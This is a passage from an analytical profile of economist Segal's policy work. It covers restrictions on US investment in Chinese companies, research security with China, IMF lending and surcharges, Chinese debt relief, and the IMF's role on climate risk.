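Segal and colleagues doubted that a ban on American investment would deprive Chinese companies of money. After President Trump's order of November 2020, the New York Stock Exchange delisted China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom. All three already traded in Hong Kong, where their share prices stayed stable and buyers from mainland China increased their holdings. China Telecom added a listing in Shanghai in August 2021. The United States had about 30 percent of the world's wealth and China 18 percent, so even a perfectly enforced American ban would leave Chinese companies with access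 to investors holding the other 52 percent, and there was little sign that other governments would join. Segal and colleagues concluded that any restriction should target the company itself, not the exchange where its shares trade, and that the bar for imposing one should be very high.

Later rules have mostly dealt with a different kind of investment. Since January 2025 the Treasury has banned some American investments in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI, and required investors to report others. Congress put a broader version into law that December. The Treasury rule largely exempts publicly traded shares and focuses on deals such as venture capital, in which investors often provide contacts and management advice as well as money. This is consistent with the team's findings, because Chinese companies can replace American money more easily than American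 expertise.

### How well did the procedure do?

All three activities had mixed ratings, so all three went on to the effectiveness check. This is unsurprising because the team had picked hard cases, but it means they never tested their expectation that most economic activity would pass at the objectives step. A trial on soybean exports, for example, would have shown whether the procedure clears ordinary trade quickly or flags a possible harm in almost everything.

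Counting fragmentation as an American aim produced a negative rating for both AI research and genomic data, but it probably didn't change the results. Without that objective, AI research would still have a negative rating for military advantage, and genomic data would still have negative ratings for military advantage and human rights. But the objective could change the result in a closer case, so a reviewer would do better to leave it out.

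The choice of seven objectives also matters, because military advantage is not among those the team rated for investment. Yet the first investment risk they named was that American money would help to modernise China's army, which was the reason for Trump's order. They mentioned the army only when explaining the rating for technological leadership, which is a different concern because a company can supply the army without leading its field. The procedure has no step to check that every risk named at the start has a matching objective.

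The most serious problem is in the investment case. The team found that the effectiveness arguments weighed against restrictions, but added that values might override economic considerations for specific companies. That would make the effectiveness check only advisory whenever human rights are at stake.

Part of the difficulty is that a ban on buying a company's shares can have two purposes. A ban meant to deprive a surveillance company of capital will probably fail, because other investors can buy the shares, but one meant to stop Americans from financing surveillance can succeed even if the company loses nothing. The team recognised that effectiveness could mean cutting a company off from American capital or from global capital, but they did not make reviewers choose. If reviewers had to state a restriction's purpose before checking whether it would work, there would be much less need for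 an override.

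## Other research, testimony and work since CSIS

Segal argued for keeping most scientific work with China open two years before she and her colleagues tried their procedure on AI research. Much of her other public work concerns the IMF, especially its dealings with countries that have borrowed more than they can repay.

### Research security

By 2019, senior American intelligence officials were describing Chinese graduate students and researchers in the United States as part of a "societal approach to stealing innovation". Lawmakers and the Trump administration proposed stricter visa rules and limits on foreigners' access to research at universities, national laboratories and companies. In *Research Collaboration in an Era of Strategic Competition*, Segal and Gerstel (2019) accepted that China posed a real risk but warned against overreacting. They argued that American innovation relied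 heavily on foreign scientists, and that American researchers needed contact with the best work elsewhere because the United States no longer clearly led every field.

Their recommendations relied mainly on existing rules. Government agencies, universities and national laboratories should protect intellectual property and make researchers disclose conflicts of interest and of commitment. A conflict of commitment arises when, for example, a professor with a full-time American post also runs a laboratory in China. Institutions should also enforce confidentiality in peer review, because reviewers see other scientists' ideas before publication.

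These rules apply to researchers' conduct, regardless of their origin, but enforcing them can still frighten people away. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Gang Chen, a Chinese-born engineering professor at MIT, with hiding ties to China from a federal funding agency, but it dropped the case a year later. Segal and Gerstel wanted both strict disclosure and a welcoming environment for foreign researchers, and prosecutions like Chen's make that environment harder to achieve.

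In the report, Segal and Gerstel also advised Washington to coordinate its policies with allies. They acknowledged that member governments of the CSIS Allied Economic Forum had paid for the work. Those governments therefore had an interest in that advice. Within the United States, Segal and Gerstel wanted better science teaching, more women and minorities in technical fields, and more ways for foreign students to stay after graduating.

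Official support for joint research has weakened since then. The United States and China renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024, but only for basic research. In *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, Wagner and Simon (2026) proposed that scientists agree on a security classification for research and monitor themselves, with advice from security officers and government liaisons. The classification would help universities identify which subjects are too sensitive to share, which they can't do just by requiring researchers to disclose who pays them.

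### The IMF and Chinese loans

In her 2018 Senate testimony, Segal presented the IMF as good value for the United States. She cited a Treasury report on 24 unusually large IMF loans made since 2008. Only Greece had missed a payment, in June 2015, and it soon caught up. The IMF's largest borrowers at the time were Argentina, Ukraine and Egypt. All three mattered to Washington, and the IMF was lending them far more than the United States gave them directly.

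A good repayment record can hide a failed programme, because a country can repay the Fund with another loan from the Fund. Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist, told the House hearing in 2022 that this was happening with Argentina, and called the 2018 loan a "huge mistake". Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, said the loan had left Argentina $44 billion deeper in debt with nothing to show for it, and that many people thought it was meant to help President Mauricio Macri's government. Segal had conceded in 2018 that some programmes fail, usually for reasons well beyond their design. But she had also said that Argentina's importance to the United States helped it win American support for the loan, and that may have been part of the problem.

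Her main concern in 2018 was Chinese lending under the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's programme for financing infrastructure abroad. The initiative might have provided more than half a trillion dollars by the end of 2017. Pakistan, Angola and Zambia were possible IMF borrowers, but reportedly no information was available on the cost, length or terms of their Chinese loans. Official statistics could also leave out government guarantees, which become public debts if the borrower can't pay. Without these figures, the IMF could not reliably judge whether a country's debts were sustainable, as it must before lending.

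China had also stayed out of the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments that share information and negotiate debt relief together. Segal thought this hurt both borrowers and other creditors. She thought secrecy might not explain all the missing information, because Chinese officials might themselves have lost track of how much their country's banks had lent. She wanted the IMF to help them count it and publish the results. She also wanted the IMF to help borrowing governments compare loan terms, and suggested requiring all its members to report more data.

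Segal also wanted the United States to offer countries other sources of money. She welcomed the BUILD Act of 2018, which created a development finance agency able to provide $60 billion, and supported a fully working Export-Import Bank. The bank helps foreign customers buy American goods, but since 2015 it had lacked enough board members to approve large deals.

Two other witnesses at the U.S. Senate hearing had different priorities. Scott Morris of the Center for Global Development also wanted China to follow the same rules as other creditors, but he doubted the popular charge that Beijing deliberately uses debt as a trap. He warned against forcing poor countries to choose between American and Chinese money. Thea Lee, president of the Economic Policy Institute, was more critical of the IMF for doing nothing about undervalued currencies. She blamed the growing trade deficit with China for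 the loss of 3.4 million American jobs between 2001 and 2017.

Segal argued that opening up trade and finance had raised living standards in the United States and elsewhere, although China had benefited without opening its own economy to the same extent. She noted that the IMF had published an annual report on trade and financial imbalances since 2012, with strong American support. This only partly answers Lee, because the IMF's reports aren't binding and Lee wanted governments to negotiate new exchange rates, as they did in the Plaza Accord of 1985.

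### Debt after the pandemic

By the House hearing in February 2022, Chinese lending was better understood. Rogoff credited the World Bank with much of the improvement, but said China still tended to postpone poor countries' debts instead of reducing them. The pandemic had made those debts harder to carry.

Segal described a two-speed recovery in which most rich economies had returned to the output expected before Covid-19, while many poorer ones had not. The poorer countries had fewer vaccines and weaker health systems, and their governments could not afford to spend as much. Jayati Ghosh, an economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, estimated the extra government spending at more than 16 percent of GDP in advanced economies, 5 percent in emerging markets and about 2 percent in low-income countries.

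Segal didn't think the IMF should buy or distribute vaccines, but she approved of its work publicising the shortage. She also supported its decision to lend more, with few conditions, and to let borrowers cut their deficits more slowly, but warned that a country that takes longer to fix its finances stays vulnerable for longer.

The G20 group of large economies had suspended the poorest countries' debt payments to governments until the end of 2021. Many private lenders and the state-owned China Development Bank did not offer the same terms. The G20 also created the Common Framework, through which China and the Paris Club governments could reduce debts together. Only Chad, Ethiopia and Zambia had applied, and only Chad had obtained the assurances it needed from creditors.

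Segal wanted the IMF, with G20 support, to press for firm deadlines and find out why other countries had not applied. The IMF could calculate how much relief a country needed, but it couldn't force creditors to agree. Zambia's experience supports her concern about delays. The country applied in early 2021 and did not reach a deal with its government creditors until June 2023.

### The dispute over surcharges

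The sharpest disagreement at the hearing was about surcharges, the extra interest the IMF charges when a loan is unusually large or takes a long time to repay. Representative Stephen Lynch said middle-income countries would pay about $4 billion in surcharges during the pandemic, and asked whether the IMF could suspend them. Representative Ayanna Pressley said Argentina alone would pay more than $3 billion through 2023, nine times the cost of vaccinating its population.

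Segal defended the surcharges, arguing that they helped build the reserves that protect the Fund against losses and that they discouraged countries from using it when they could borrow elsewhere. If members of Congress were worried about debt, she said, they should deal with all of a country's debt instead of singling out surcharges.

Ghosh replied that the IMF's own projections showed it could reach its reserve target without the money. She also pointed out that the IMF decides how much to lend, then penalises the borrower for a large loan. Stiglitz said the arguments for surcharges "make absolutely no sense". The IMF almost always gets its money back because borrowers repay it before other creditors, and the charges take foreign currency from countries already short of it.

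Rogoff backed Segal's call to look at the whole debt, although he could see a case for suspending the charges during the pandemic. When the subcommittee's chairman, Jim Himes, gave Segal another chance to defend the charges, she replied that if governments give relief and private creditors do not, public lenders bear the cost without solving the country's problem.

This was her best argument, because money saved on surcharges could go to bondholders or Chinese banks. But it supports making other creditors share the cost, and it doesn't show that surcharges are the right way to protect the IMF. Her point about reserves is also weaker now. The Fund reached its reserve target in 2024, and that October its board reduced the surcharges without abolishing them.

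### Climate risk

Segal and several Republicans also disagreed about the IMF's role in climate policy. She thought ignoring climate change would conflict with the IMF's mandate, because storms, droughts and a sudden shift away from fossil fuels can damage public budgets and banks. But she worried that if the IMF treated too many subjects as essential to economic stability, it would become less effective and more like a development agency.

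She suggested concentrating on the IMF's regular reviews of its members' economies. All members have to take part in these, including the largest carbon emitters, many of which haven't borrowed from the Fund for decades, if ever. Representative French Hill, who opposed turning the IMF into a climate lender, agreed that studying countries' climate risks was a worthy use of its economists.

Lending was more contentious. When Himes asked how ignoring climate change could hurt the IMF, Segal gave the example of a country that depends on fossil fuel exports and might be unable to repay its loan if buyers disappeared. Rogoff found the general argument "a bit of a stretch", since most IMF loans last only two to four years. Representative Warren Davidson agreed, noting that even aggressive models project the sea rising by less than a centimetre a year.

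Davidson's objection is stronger against slow damage than against Segal's example, because demand for a fuel can fall within a few years. Even with short loans, the IMF could still be lending to a country when slower damage arrives. Ghosh said Pakistan had been under IMF programmes for almost four decades.

Segal also supported the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, a proposed IMF fund that would make longer-term loans for purposes such as addressing climate change and preparing for pandemics. Richer countries could finance it with their special drawing rights, reserve assets that the IMF creates and distributes among its members. The IMF had issued $650 billion of these in August 2021, mostly to countries that didn't need them. A borrower would need a regular IMF programme and a set of relevant reforms to qualify.

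Ghosh thought the trust was too small at $50 billion and would add to countries' debts, and she wanted grants instead. Segal thought the main difficulty was dividing the work between the IMF, which is responsible for financial stability, and the World Bank, which is responsible for development. Both would have to contribute without the IMF taking over the World Bank's job. The IMF's board approved the trust two months later.

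She returned to climate in *Why climate risk belongs in economic management*, an article for SDG Action, which covers the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. She emphasised how the countries themselves could benefit from including climate risks in economic planning. Extreme weather and gradual warming already harm their economies, and such planning could help them attract money for flood defences and other protection.

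American policy has since moved away from this position. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the IMF spent disproportionate time on climate change, gender and social issues. Segal's narrower case for climate work in country reviews is easier to defend against that criticism than climate lending, because the Fund's job already includes monitoring threats to economic stability.

### Posts since CSIS

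After her senior fellowship, Segal kept a non-resident post at CSIS, and the US Chamber of Commerce listed her as a speaker under that title. The post no longer appears on her E3G profile, so it has probably ended.

The undated profile lists three current posts. Segal works in Washington as a senior associate in E3G's Finance & Resilience team. She also holds a non-resident fellowship at the Center for Global Development and sits on a public policy working group of the Bretton Woods Committee, a private organisation that promotes support for the IMF, the World Bank and similar institutions. The dates she started these posts are not public.

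The Center for Global Development also says she has presented to the National Science Board and the Association of American Universities, both natural audiences for her work on research security. Her work at E3G covers the world economy, finance and the international financial institutions. Neither organisation's profile of her mentions AI or export controls, and she has no known signed work on either subject from 2025 or 2026.
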